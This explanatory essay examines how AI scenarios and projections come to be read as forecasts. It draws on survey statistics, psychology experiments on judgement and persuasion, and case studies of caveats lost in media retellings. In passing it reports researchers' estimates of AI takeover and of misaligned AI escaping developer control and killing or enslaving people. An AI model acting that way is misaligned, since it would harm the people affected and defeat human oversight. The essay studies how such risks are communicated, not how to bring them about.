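# How AI scenarios come to be read as forecasts

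## What scenarios, projections and forecasts each claim

An AI scenario is an account of how artificial intelligence, or a catastrophe involving it, might unfold. AI companies, research groups, think tanks and financial commentators all publish them. Some are stories with dates and characters. Others extend a trend a few years ahead, or are briefings for officials who have to prepare for emergencies. Most are not presented as predictions, but many readers take them that way, especially when they see only a headline or an extract.

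The confusion is older than AI, and loose vocabulary adds to it. In Full Fact's *How media reporting of modelling has shaped our understanding of the pandemic* (2021), the statistician Thomas House distinguished projections, which carry present trends forward a week or two, from scenarios, which explore what could happen over a year. Neither was really a prediction, he said, but the media called them all predictions. Scientists also use the terms loosely. The British government's modelling group called its published models "neither forecasts nor predictions" where they assumed no change in policy or behaviour, but it also gave some estimates with "prediction intervals", a technical term for ranges of uncertainty. Another modeller told Full Fact that he wished journalists would concentrate on "what the models predict".

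An author's verb is therefore a poor guide to whether a statement is a scenario, a projection or a forecast. The table sorts statements by what the author asserts and what would count against it.

| Kind of statement | What the author asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | An outcome has a certain chance, all things considered | A record in which events rated at 80% happen much more or much less often than that |
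| Projection | An outcome follows if stated assumptions hold | The assumptions hold and the outcome does not follow, or the derivation contains an error |
| Scenario | A course of events is possible | An impossible or contradictory step in the story |
| Scenario-forecast | A course of events is possible and close to what the author expects | Events that soon depart from the main line of the story |
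| Reasonable worst case | A severe case is plausible enough to prepare for | Evidence that the case could not occur, or that planners overlooked a worse one that was just as plausible |
| Tabletop exercise | Nothing about the future: organisers invent a situation so that participants can rehearse their decisions | Nothing in later events, though the exercise fails if it teaches the participants nothing they can use |

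A forecast that gives an event an 80% chance is not proved wrong if the event doesn't happen. One common score squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so an 80% forecast gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Judging a forecaster well takes an average score over many forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers, points out that predictions of advanced AI have no such record yet. A forecast also can't be scored until its outcome is defined. In an expert survey cited in the report, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

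A reasonable worst case invites a different mistake, since a mild outcome appears to discredit it. In 2009 the British government announced that swine flu might kill 65,000 people. The disease killed 457, and in 2020 a widely shared graphic used the larger number to criticise the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, whose modelling lay behind it. The Ferret's *Fact check* (2020) established that the government had published the number as one of its "reasonable worst-case estimates against which to plan". Preparing for 65,000 deaths may have been sound planning even though far fewer people died.

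### Three questions a scenario can answer

The word "scenario" covers more than one kind of work. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) uses a classification from Börjeson and colleagues, who sorted scenarios by the question they address: what will happen (predictive), what can happen (explorative), or how people could reach a chosen target (normative). Only the first question calls for a probability. Someone writing a normative scenario might start from a safe and prosperous 2040 and work backwards through the treaties and laws that would lead there, even if they think that path is improbable.

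The division is slightly at odds with the same paper's remark that scenario-writing does not try to predict at all. The remark does fit the explorative work by Kieslich and colleagues. They asked news consumers, content creators and technology developers to write stories of about 300 words on harm that generative AI might do to the news five years on, and offered a bonus for the best tenth. Stories were judged on whether they were creative, specific, believable and plausible, not on whether they described the most likely future.

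Professional scenario sets can also be built without estimating how likely each scenario is. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI comes to automate AI research and whether a binding international agreement exists. Of the 512 possible combinations, the team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It grouped the rest into about ten storylines, which it then revised with outside experts. It considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it. It also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The share of published storylines that end badly therefore reflects what the team thought policymakers should consider,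 and is a poor guide to how likely a bad outcome is.

Scenarios usually don't claim to predict what will happen, but scenario-forecasts do, so the label "scenario" is not a reliable disclaimer. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about superhuman AI, but it was also presented as close to what its authors expected. The Citrini essay, at the other extreme, is fiction written as a report from the future. Readers cannot tell from the narrative form alone which kind of text they are reading.

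### The missing terms

The difference between a projection and a forecast has an exact expression. Let Y be an outcome and A an assumption, and write P(Y|A) for the probability of Y given that A is true. Then

P(Y) = P(Y|A)P(A) + P(Y|not A)P(not A)

A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, P(Y), while a projection gives only P(Y|A), the probability of that outcome if an assumption A holds. The projection leaves open both how likely A is and what happens without it. Suppose a model puts the chance of some disaster at 90% if governments do nothing. An official who accepts that projection, gives inaction a 10% chance, and thinks the disaster has a 5% chance if governments act should put the overall chance of disaster at 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 13.5%. A colleague who accepts the same projection but regards inaction as certain should put it at 90%.

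Projections can come from expert judgement as well as numerical models. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting). The survey presented several hypothetical findings and asked how fast AI would advance, and with what effects on society, if they occurred. Each answer is a conditional forecast, a judgement of P(Y|A), and does not commit the respondent to a view on whether the findings will occur.

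Conditional forecasts can be more useful than plain ones. Sarma and colleagues argue that a 20% chance of some event tells an official little about whether a given policy would change that chance, so they want forecasters to organise their work around conditional questions. They add that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on the probabilities. But it is a mistake to quote the probability of Y given A, P(Y|A), as though it were the overall probability of Y, P(Y).

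### "Experts expect AGI in 2050"

Readers can overlook the condition attached to a forecast even when all the numbers are published. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this to happen, if it happened at all.

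The median expert put the probability at 80%. The median year, assuming it happens, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' figures can be treated as one person's beliefs, with A as agreement before 2100 and Y as agreement by 2050. Y cannot occur without A, so the second term of the formula is zero and P(Y) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. This person therefore thinks a panel majority for AGI by 2050 is less likely than not. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median, the date by which the event is as likely as not, falls where the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is between 2050 and 2065, and linear interpolation puts it at about 2057.

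The summary "Experts expect AGI in 2050" therefore gives a date some years too early. The institute's own subheading comes close to this summary, with "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", although the paragraph below it includes the condition that the subheading omits.

The 40% may not be any panelist's own estimate, because the institute took the median of each answer separately, and the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. For example, three experts might give AGI before 2100 a 50%, 80% and 90% chance and, assuming it arrives by then, give 2050 or earlier a 50%, 30% and 90% chance. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the survey, and their product is 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives a 25%, 24% and 81% chance of AGI by 2050, with a median of 25%.

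Panelists agreeing that AGI exists is also not quite the same event as AGI existing. The Forecasting Research Institute has had a problem with this kind of distinction before. After it introduced the panel, a critic traced an error to a survey question framed as a prediction of other people's judgements, and the institute revised its report and the accompanying post.

### 510,000 deaths

In the AGI example the lost condition moves a date by some years. In the best-known case from epidemiology the condition carried nearly everything. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, simulated the epidemic in the United States and in Great Britain (the United Kingdom without Northern Ireland). Their model placed individuals in households, schools and workplaces and let the virus pass between them.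 The team at Imperial College London assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infections would end in death. They then ran the model under different policies. For Great Britain it gave these totals:

| Condition | Deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in people's behaviour | about 510,000 |
| The most effective "mitigation": isolation of cases, quarantine of their households, distancing for the over-70s | about 250,000 |
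| "Suppression" by isolation, household quarantine and distancing for everyone | 85,000 to 98,000 |
| The same, with schools and universities closed as well | 8,700 to 39,000 |

The ranges reflect how early the government reacts. Ferguson and colleagues introduced the first row with "In the (unlikely) absence of any control measures", and they thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour even without orders. They also introduced the 510,000 figure with "we would predict", where "would" makes the prediction conditional.

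To turn the table into a forecast, a reader has to assign a probability to each row. Someone who in March 2020 gave no measures a 10% chance, mitigation 40%, and full suppression with 24,000 deaths 50% would have expected 51,000 + 100,000 + 12,000 = 163,000 deaths. Other probabilities give other totals, and the Imperial team published no probabilities. Quoting 510,000 alone as the expected toll assigns a 100% probability to the no-measures row, which the team called unlikely.

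Some early coverage kept the condition attached to the death toll. Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course on coronavirus* (2020) said that 510,000 Britons "could die" if governments took no extreme action. Nine days after the paper appeared, with Britain in lockdown, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. TheBlaze, an American conservative outlet, reported that he had "drastically revised his estimates". Its article repeated the condition on the first figure but still treated the two numbers as successive estimates of the same thing. The Dispatch's *Did a British Scientist Retract His Prediction That the U.K. Would Have 500,000 deaths* explained that he had retracted nothing, because the smaller number assumed the measures that the government had since adopted. By November, The Ferret was checking the claim that Ferguson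 had predicted 500,000 deaths, with no condition attached, and rated it false.

A writer in The Spectator Australia raised a better objection than the supposed retraction, arguing that the first row described circumstances that could never exist because the public and the government were bound to react to a lethal epidemic. The Imperial team largely conceded this in its own remarks about behaviour. The objection counts against treating 510,000 as a realistic alternative outcome. It does not make the projection false, and a baseline that nobody expects can still be used to compare policies.

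A projection that assumes no mitigation is very hard to test. The Daily Economy's *The Failure of Imperial College Modeling Is Far Worse than We Knew* used Sweden, for which the Imperial team had projected up to 90,157 deaths with no mitigation. It was right to look for a country closer to that assumption, but Swedes also changed their habits and their government also imposed some limits, so a lower toll there can't settle whether the projection was wrong. Checking the model's projections for partial measures would be a fairer test.

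A conditional claim can prove wrong when its condition comes true. In July 2021, before England lifted its remaining restrictions, Ferguson called it "almost inevitable" that the country would reach 100,000 cases a day once they were lifted. England lifted them, and within a month, according to Full Fact, he had admitted that the projection was "off". That projection counts as an error, but the 510,000 projection does not, because its condition was not met.

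### "If this trend holds"

A single document can make more than one of these kinds of claim. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on the use of AI to develop AI. The essay reports that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time the tasks take a skilled human, had risen from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later, and was doubling roughly every four months. It says that "if this trend holds", tasks that take a person days "could come into range this year", and in 2027 AI systems "could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks". A footnote adds that the measure refers to tasks at which systems succeed half the time.

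On its face this is a projection, and the arithmetic is sound. Starting from 12 hours of work in March 2026, doubling every four months gives 48 hours in November and 96 hours, or more than two working weeks, by March 2027. Even at the older pace of doubling every seven months, the figure reaches 96 hours by the end of 2027. The probability of the conclusion if the trend continues, P(Y|A), is therefore close to 1, and the main question is how likely the trend is to continue, P(A).

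The essay gives some indication of P(A) later, when it describes three futures. It includes the first, in which the trend stalls, "for completeness", and says this is not likely. It says the world is probably heading into the second, in which AI automates much of AI development while people still set the direction. The essay gives no numbers, and a trend that has not stalled may still have slowed. Taken together, though, these passages come close to a forecast that AI systems will more likely than not be able to do tasks that take weeks in 2027, if succeeding half the time counts as being able to do them. It is fair to infer from the whole essay that Anthropic holds this view, but the sentence about 2027 is not enough on its own to support that inference, and no passage supports a figure such as 90%.

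Small changes of wording can turn a conditional projection into a forecast. A summary of *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), posted on another site under the same title, says days-long tasks are "expected within this year". It keeps part of the condition, "At current acceleration", but drops "could". It also reports tasks that take a human four minutes as four minutes of autonomous work by the machine, which is a different measurement. Anthropic has made bolder claims elsewhere, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses one of them. A reader who remembers that prediction may well read it into the June 2026 essay, which does not repeat it.

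### What counts as a misreading

A misreading here means crediting an author with a probability the author did not assert. Readers may treat an assumption as certain, as people did with the 510,000 deaths, or infer that an author thinks a storyline is likely because it appears in a published set. An author can assert a probability in words, as in "Anthropic expects", or with a number, as in "Anthropic gives a 70% chance".

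Readers can draw their own conclusions from a projection. An official who combines the Imperial projection with a personal estimate that the government will do nothing, and so expects half a million deaths, has not misread the projection, as long as the official presents that forecast as their own. The definition does not settle who is at fault for a misreading, since an author can bury a condition or use "predict" in a sentence where only "would" marks the claim as conditional. Later events do not change whether a reader reported a claim accurately. If AI systems complete several-week tasks in 2027, a reader who changed "could" to "will" in 2026 will still have misreported what Favaro and Clark wrote.

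## Why readers hear a prediction even when the label is there

Readers often meet a scenario after someone else has cut its caveats, but even people who have the whole document, label included, can come away thinking that its events are likely. Psychologists have described several habits of judgement that could cause this. Their experiments asked people about floods, elections and the working week, so applying the results to AI takes some inference. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda drawn up with the help of experts, still listed the reception of AI forecasts as a subject to investigate. The questions on this subject were how audiences respond to different ways of presenting a forecast, including scenarios, and whether the response depends on what people think the presenter intends.

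### Added detail

A story can't be more likely than any one of its parts. A deadly flood in North America is at least as likely as a California earthquake that causes one, because the first includes every case of the second. People who rank the combination as more likely commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the chance of a disaster in 1983 (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Half of them estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the pull of a few very high answers, was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood.

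They repeated the test on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension at 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The forecasters also gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a lower chance (0.22%) than the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36%).

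Tversky and Kahneman's explanation resembles the confusion between P(Y|A) and P(Y). People find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are together. A forecaster who reads about the invasion of Poland may think that relations would surely break down afterward, and this raises their estimate for the whole sequence. Headlines about the 510,000 deaths left out the condition, whereas here the reader sees it but gives it too little weight.

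Another of their tests suggests that the causal link matters more than the extra words. They asked 115 students which was more probable: that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58% chose it. When the age belonged to a different man in the survey, only 29% of a new group made the equivalent mistake. In other problems, adding a motive for a crime made the crime seem more likely, particularly if the motive was believable but people wouldn't have thought of it themselves. AI scenarios tend to supply causes of this kind, since most readers have never considered how an AI system might get out of its developer's control, for example.

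The gap between how a detailed story feels and how likely it is can become large. Suppose a scenario has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it. The chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁸ ≈ 17%

A reader who checks each step separately will find it likely, but the whole story has only about a one-in-six chance of happening as written.

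The 17% is the chance that the whole story happens, but the catastrophe at its end could also arrive by another route. If there is a 20% chance of that when the story breaks down, the overall chance of the catastrophe is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.2, or about a third. Critics who multiply the probabilities of a scenario's steps and present the product as the chance of disaster therefore make a mistake too, because they leave out the other routes. The product also depends heavily on the chance of each step given the ones before. If one underlying cause drives most of the steps, the later ones may be close to certain once the early ones have happened. With eight steps at 95% each, the chance of the whole story is 66%.

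The same error makes reassuring scenarios seem more likely than they are. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging a plan by scenarios leads people to overestimate its chance of success, because success follows one path of likely steps while failure can happen in many unlikely ways. If a safety plan relies on eight safeguards, each with a 95% chance of holding given that the others before it have held, there is a 34% chance that at least one fails. Each failure is too unlikely to make a convincing story by itself, so a reader may overlook their combined probability.

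It is unclear how far these results carry over to published scenarios. The extra detail made an invasion of Poland seem somewhat less remote to the forecasters, but their answers stayed below 1% in every version, which doesn't show that they came to expect one. The descriptions were also only a sentence long. A scenario with characters and dates might have a stronger effect, or it might give a sceptical reader more to object to.

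Researchers have long disputed what the fallacy shows about human reasoning. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities, for example how many people out of 100 fit a description. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found fewer errors with such questions. Collins reviews the exchange in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* and accepts that several of the proposed mental shortcuts have weaknesses, but is much less sympathetic to the attempt to overturn the findings. The dispute matters less for scenarios than it might seem, because scenario authors rarely give readers a count out of 100.

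Other critics blame the wording. Someone who sees both "a suspension of relations" and "an invasion and a suspension" might take the shorter phrase to mean a suspension without an invasion. That may explain some results, but not the Istanbul ones. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that each group of forecasters there saw only one of the two statements, so they had no second statement to compare it with. The post then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

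### Imagining the outcome

People also judge an event more likely after they have pictured it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning were more likely to predict that he would win, and the same was true of Gerald Ford.

Earlier researchers had found a similar effect when they asked people to explain how a hypothetical event could come about, and they credited it to the causal connections people make as they explain. Carroll suspected that imagining the event was enough. People judge an event to be more likely when it comes to mind easily, a habit known as the availability heuristic, and imagining an event makes it easier to bring to mind later. A narrative scenario helps readers imagine an event and also explains how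 it could come about, so it should have some effect under either account.

Later experiments extended the finding from elections to people's own lives. Gregory and colleagues (1982) found that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested became more convinced that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. Other work found that imagining an event repeatedly strengthens the effect. This could matter for officials and researchers who meet the same AI storyline in a report, a workshop and a tabletop exercise, even if they are told each time that it is hypothetical.

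The election was well suited to producing the effect, because either candidate could plausibly win and the students had no strong reason to resist the suggestion. A reader who thinks an AI takeover is absurd may struggle to picture one, and on Carroll's account, trying to imagine an event that is hard to picture should make it seem little or no more likely. The students also imagined the outcome themselves, whereas the reader of a scenario follows what someone else has imagined.

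The outcome the students imagined also mattered. If the same holds for longer texts, a scenario with a single storyline should push readers towards that storyline, while a set of scenarios with opposed endings should push them less if it describes each ending in comparable detail. One sentence saying that things may turn out well would not do much to balance a page on disaster.

### Remembering the message without the warning

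A label that works at first may stop working later. People who receive a persuasive message with a reason to distrust it sometimes agree with it more weeks later than they did initially. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, and the reason for distrust a discounting cue. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield named the effect in 1949, after a study of a propaganda film that the US Army had shown its soldiers. The film's influence on the soldiers' opinions was larger nine weeks after the showing than five days after it.

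Readers may treat a scenario as a prediction without having forgotten its label. In 1951, Hovland and Weiss found that most people could still recall the untrustworthy source of a message when asked. They suggested that someone thinking about the subject recalls the argument without also recalling why they doubted it. If the same is true of scenarios, a reader who correctly answers "yes, it was hypothetical" when asked may still plan around the scenario's dates when nobody asks.

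Other researchers had trouble reproducing the effect. In 1974, Gillig and Greenwald ran seven tests on 656 people and did not find a delayed rise in agreement. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 17 experiments designed to find out when the effect occurs. In the last one, people read a message against a four-day working week and gave their opinions immediately and again six weeks later. When the discounting cue came after the full message, agreement rose by 0.30 standard deviations over the six weeks. When the cue came first, agreement fell by 0.08, which is too small to distinguish from no change. Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that the message and the cue both lose influence over time, and that the cue's influence fades faster when it comes last.

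*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) provides the best overall evidence, pooling 72 data sets from 24 reports. The figures below are average changes in agreement from the first measurement to the later one, in standard deviations. "Engaged readers" are people who read the message more than once, had a personal stake in the issue or already knew a lot about it.

| What people received | Change in agreement over time |
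|---|---|
| A message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 |
| A message with a discounting cue, all studies | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |
| A message followed by a discounting cue, engaged readers | about +0.25 |
| A discounting cue followed by a message, engaged readers | −0.06 to +0.02 |

Across all the studies, people who received a discounting cue gained no more than people who had read nothing, so there was no general sleeper effect in the strict sense. The effect did appear when the cue came last and the reader was engaged. A rise of 0.25 standard deviations is modest, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 60th percentile. Most participants were students, and the typical delay was two or three weeks.

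The conditions are still awkward for scenario writers because they fit the readers those writers most want to reach. An official who studies a scenario closely, knows the field and has decisions to make about it is more like the engaged reader in these studies than a person who skims the headline is. This evidence suggests that a label on the first page should work reasonably well for such a reader, but that a paragraph of limitations at the end or a correction the following week should work less well, because both come after the message.

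*The continued influence effect and situation models*, a study of how people keep using information after it is retracted, suggests why the order might matter. People who learn early how far they can trust a source build that into their mental picture of the events. Those who learn it late have already formed the picture, and they store the new information separately, with a link that fades. Once the link has faded, they may also see the text again in a form that doesn't restore it. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on fake news, gives the example of a friend forwarding an article without its "disputed" tag, and concludes that such warnings help only briefly.

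Most cues in the experiments marked the message as false or its source as unreliable. The label "scenario" is a weaker kind of cue because it only limits what a trustworthy author is claiming. Another finding may therefore be more relevant when the author is a well-known laboratory or research group. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2016), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, reported that weak messages from a credible source can also gain influence over time. Trials of caveats themselves are a better guide to what a label achieves than either line of research.

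### When publication is evidence

It can still be reasonable to consider an event more likely after reading a scenario about it. People who work inside an AI company can see results that outsiders cannot, and they may have picked one danger out of hundreds because of something they know. Their choice is some evidence, even though they give no probability.

How much the estimate should rise follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

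odds after publication = odds before × P(published | it will happen) / P(published | it won't)

Suppose a reader starts out giving a scenario a 5% chance of happening. Out of 100 such scenarios, 5 will happen and 95 won't. If the authors are three times as likely to publish a scenario that will happen as one that won't, they might publish 3 of the 5 and 19 of the 95. Then 3 of the 22 published scenarios will happen, so the probability for a published scenario is about 14%. The authors don't have to know which scenarios will happen, as long as their information makes them somewhat better than chance at picking them.

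If the authors choose a scenario for its severity alone, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 5%. Readers can already see how severe the scenario is, so learning why the authors chose it adds nothing. Other ways of choosing give other estimates. The ratios in this table are illustrative, not measured.

| How the authors choose | Ratio | A 5% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| They favour what they expect | 3 | 14% |
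| They drop what they find implausible, then choose for usefulness | 1.8 | 9% |
| They choose by severity alone | 1 | 5% |
| They look for surprises that others have neglected because they seem unlikely | 0.5 | 3% |

The second row roughly describes how the Centre for Future Generations chose its storylines. The ratio of 1.8 assumes that authors keep nine in ten of the scenarios that will happen and half of those that won't. A reasonable worst case also belongs near this row. The public could infer little more from the British government's worst-case figure of 65,000 swine flu deaths than that officials did not consider such a toll absurd.

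To know which row of the table applies, a reader needs to know what else the authors considered and why they left it out. The most useful question is whether they would have published the same scenario if they had thought it half as likely. If they would have, because its purpose was to test an emergency plan, its publication is little evidence of how likely it is. If they would have written about something else, their choice is evidence about its likelihood. A statement of method can answer this question, but the label "this is a scenario, not a prediction" cannot, since authors in every row could truthfully use it.

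If the authors don't say how they chose their scenarios, the reader has to average over the possible methods. Suppose a reader thinks they were equally likely to choose by expectation, publishing 60% of the scenarios that will happen and 20% of the rest, or by severity, publishing 20% of both. The average rates are 40% and 20%, so the reader should use a ratio of 2, which raises a prior probability of 5% to just under 10%.

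For a scenario to count as evidence, its authors must also know something the reader does not. An engineer who has seen the same internal results has already included them in the 5% and should not count them again when they appear in an essay. The same applies to several scenarios with the same plot. If two groups reach it independently, each with a ratio of 3, the odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19, or about 32%. If the second group took the plot from the first, its scenario adds little or nothing, and the reader should stay near 14%. AI scenario writers read one another's work and often consult the same experts, so full independence is probably rare.

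Even if publication counts as evidence for a scenario, a highly detailed story remains unlikely. If the exact sequence of events starts with a chance of one in a thousand, tripling its odds raises that to about three in a thousand. Publication can reasonably support a higher estimate for the general kind of event, such as a serious cyberattack by an AI system, but not for the month, the company and the chain of decisions in the narrative.

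## How caveats and authorship are lost in republication

Many people who hear about a scenario never read it. They get it from a headline, an extract, a translation or a chatbot's summary, and in each case a person or program selects what to keep. The details lost are usually the conditions attached to a claim, its probability, its date or the name of whoever made it.

These losses are easy to see in retellings of a lecture that Paul Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026, because anyone can check them against a transcript. Christiano is an AI safety researcher and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit arm of the company behind ChatGPT. According to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he told the audience that he thought there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He added that nobody had a quantitative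 model of such an event, so any number was subjective opinion. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if developers built the technology as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, but thought that the risk "remains exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. He was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI.

The coin flip is a conditional forecast, and "exceptionally high" is an unconditional one given in words instead of a number. A newspaper that reported Christiano as predicting grave danger would have been right. The errors in the retellings concern how likely the danger is, when it might come and under what conditions.

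### What goes at each step

Headlines tend to omit the conditions attached to warnings. When Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026, he wrote that if people built superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) "without more robust alignment", he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Alignment here means making an AI system's aims match what people intend. In its headline, which began *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*, Mint reported only that AI could "kill" most people. The headline left out the condition, which a laboratory or a government might do something about, though the article quoted it in full.

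Lack of space is a weak excuse for dropping caveats and attribution from a headline. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) includes both a "could" and an attribution in ten words. The Bulgarian site Vesti.bg republished a New York Post article as *Четири сценария, по които ИИ може да ни унищожи* ("Four scenarios by which AI may destroy us", 2026).

Excerpts leave out the text around the chosen sentence. The short description that accompanies a link is often the only part of an article people see. According to the description of *AI Giants Prepare for a “Catastrophic AI Event”* (Kyrylenko, 2026), which is about companies planning for a disaster, some of their executives considered a disaster "inevitable". An excerpt can be accurate word for word and still mislead. Christiano did say "something like a coin flip", but without the clause about the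 fastest possible development, the phrase reads as his overall estimate, which he had said he hoped was much lower.

Paraphrase can join separate statements into a claim that the speaker did not make. *Член совета директоров OpenAI заявляет, что уже через год мы можем оказаться* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian site Channel 24 based on one in Futurism, said that AI accidents could become the most likely cause of death within a few months. In the lecture, Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but gave no date. He said separately that there was meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months.

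The same article left the probability out of its headline, which stated that people may be enslaved or dead within a year. Further down, it credited Christiano with estimating about a 20% chance of a year in which misaligned AI stops people from living normally, with death and enslavement among the possibilities. "May" is compatible with 20%, but also with 1% or 90%, so someone who reads only the headline cannot tell that the estimate left about an 80% chance of avoiding this outcome.

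Translation can change the small words that often convey how probable something is. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* relied on a Business Insider report of the lecture. In its Romanian headline, Christiano tells people that they will most likely die in an accident caused by AI. He had said that an AI accident was the most likely *reason* they would die, which is a weaker claim. Suppose someone has a 25% chance of dying in an AI accident, 20% of dying from heart disease, 20% from cancer, and 35% from many other causes that are each less likely. An AI accident is then the most likely cause of death, but there is a 75% chance that the person dies of something else.

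Aggregators, which rewrite or repost other outlets' stories, tend to omit the author's name. Readers then can't tell whether a claim came from a researcher, a reporter or a machine, and they can't look for the original to check for conditions lost in republication.

These losses add up because someone who works only from the previous copy can't restore a condition that has already been dropped. If each of six people in a row keeps a condition nine times out of ten, the chance that it survives is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Someone who goes back to the original can restore it, so one careful journalist late in a chain can do more than several careful ones at the start.

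### Measuring the loss

In *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied in the laboratory how information changes as people pass it on. They gave one person information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a disputed antibacterial agent used in household products. That person told a second, who told a third, and so on through a chain of ten people. The messages became shorter and less accurate as they travelled, and different chains ended up with different messages.

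Participants conveyed their sense of how dangerous triclosan was better than they conveyed the facts about it. They reshaped the message to fit what they already believed, and so passed on their own judgement of the risk. In computer simulations of this process, small initial biases grew more extreme, even when the first message contradicted them. People who thought triclosan harmless would have passed on a reassuring version, so the result doesn't imply that retelling always makes a message more frightening. Similarly, readers who already fear AI might retell an AI scenario as a firm prediction, while those who don't might retell it as a joke.

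The losses can also begin with the people who publish the work. For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases on health and biomedical research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared the releases with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. They looked for advice to readers that went further than the article's own, causal claims drawn from correlations, and claims about humans drawn from research on animals.

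| Exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the press release did | News stories that contained it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans from animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, as the last column shows, but they exaggerated far more often when the university had done so first. The study was observational, so it can't prove that press releases caused the difference. Some findings may be easy for anyone to overstate. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage.

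Reporting a scenario as a forecast is like reporting a correlation as a cause, because in both cases the writer replaces the author's claim with a stronger kind. If the British pattern holds for AI, the summary that a laboratory or research group posts with its own scenario deserves at least as much scrutiny as the newspaper coverage. None of these studies tested that directly, and university press offices in 2011 worked under different pressures from AI companies today.

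Chatbots have since become another way people learn what a document says. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for summaries that claimed more than the source did. A typical change is from the past tense to the present, so that a treatment that "was effective" in one group of patients becomes one that "is effective", with the limits of the study left out.

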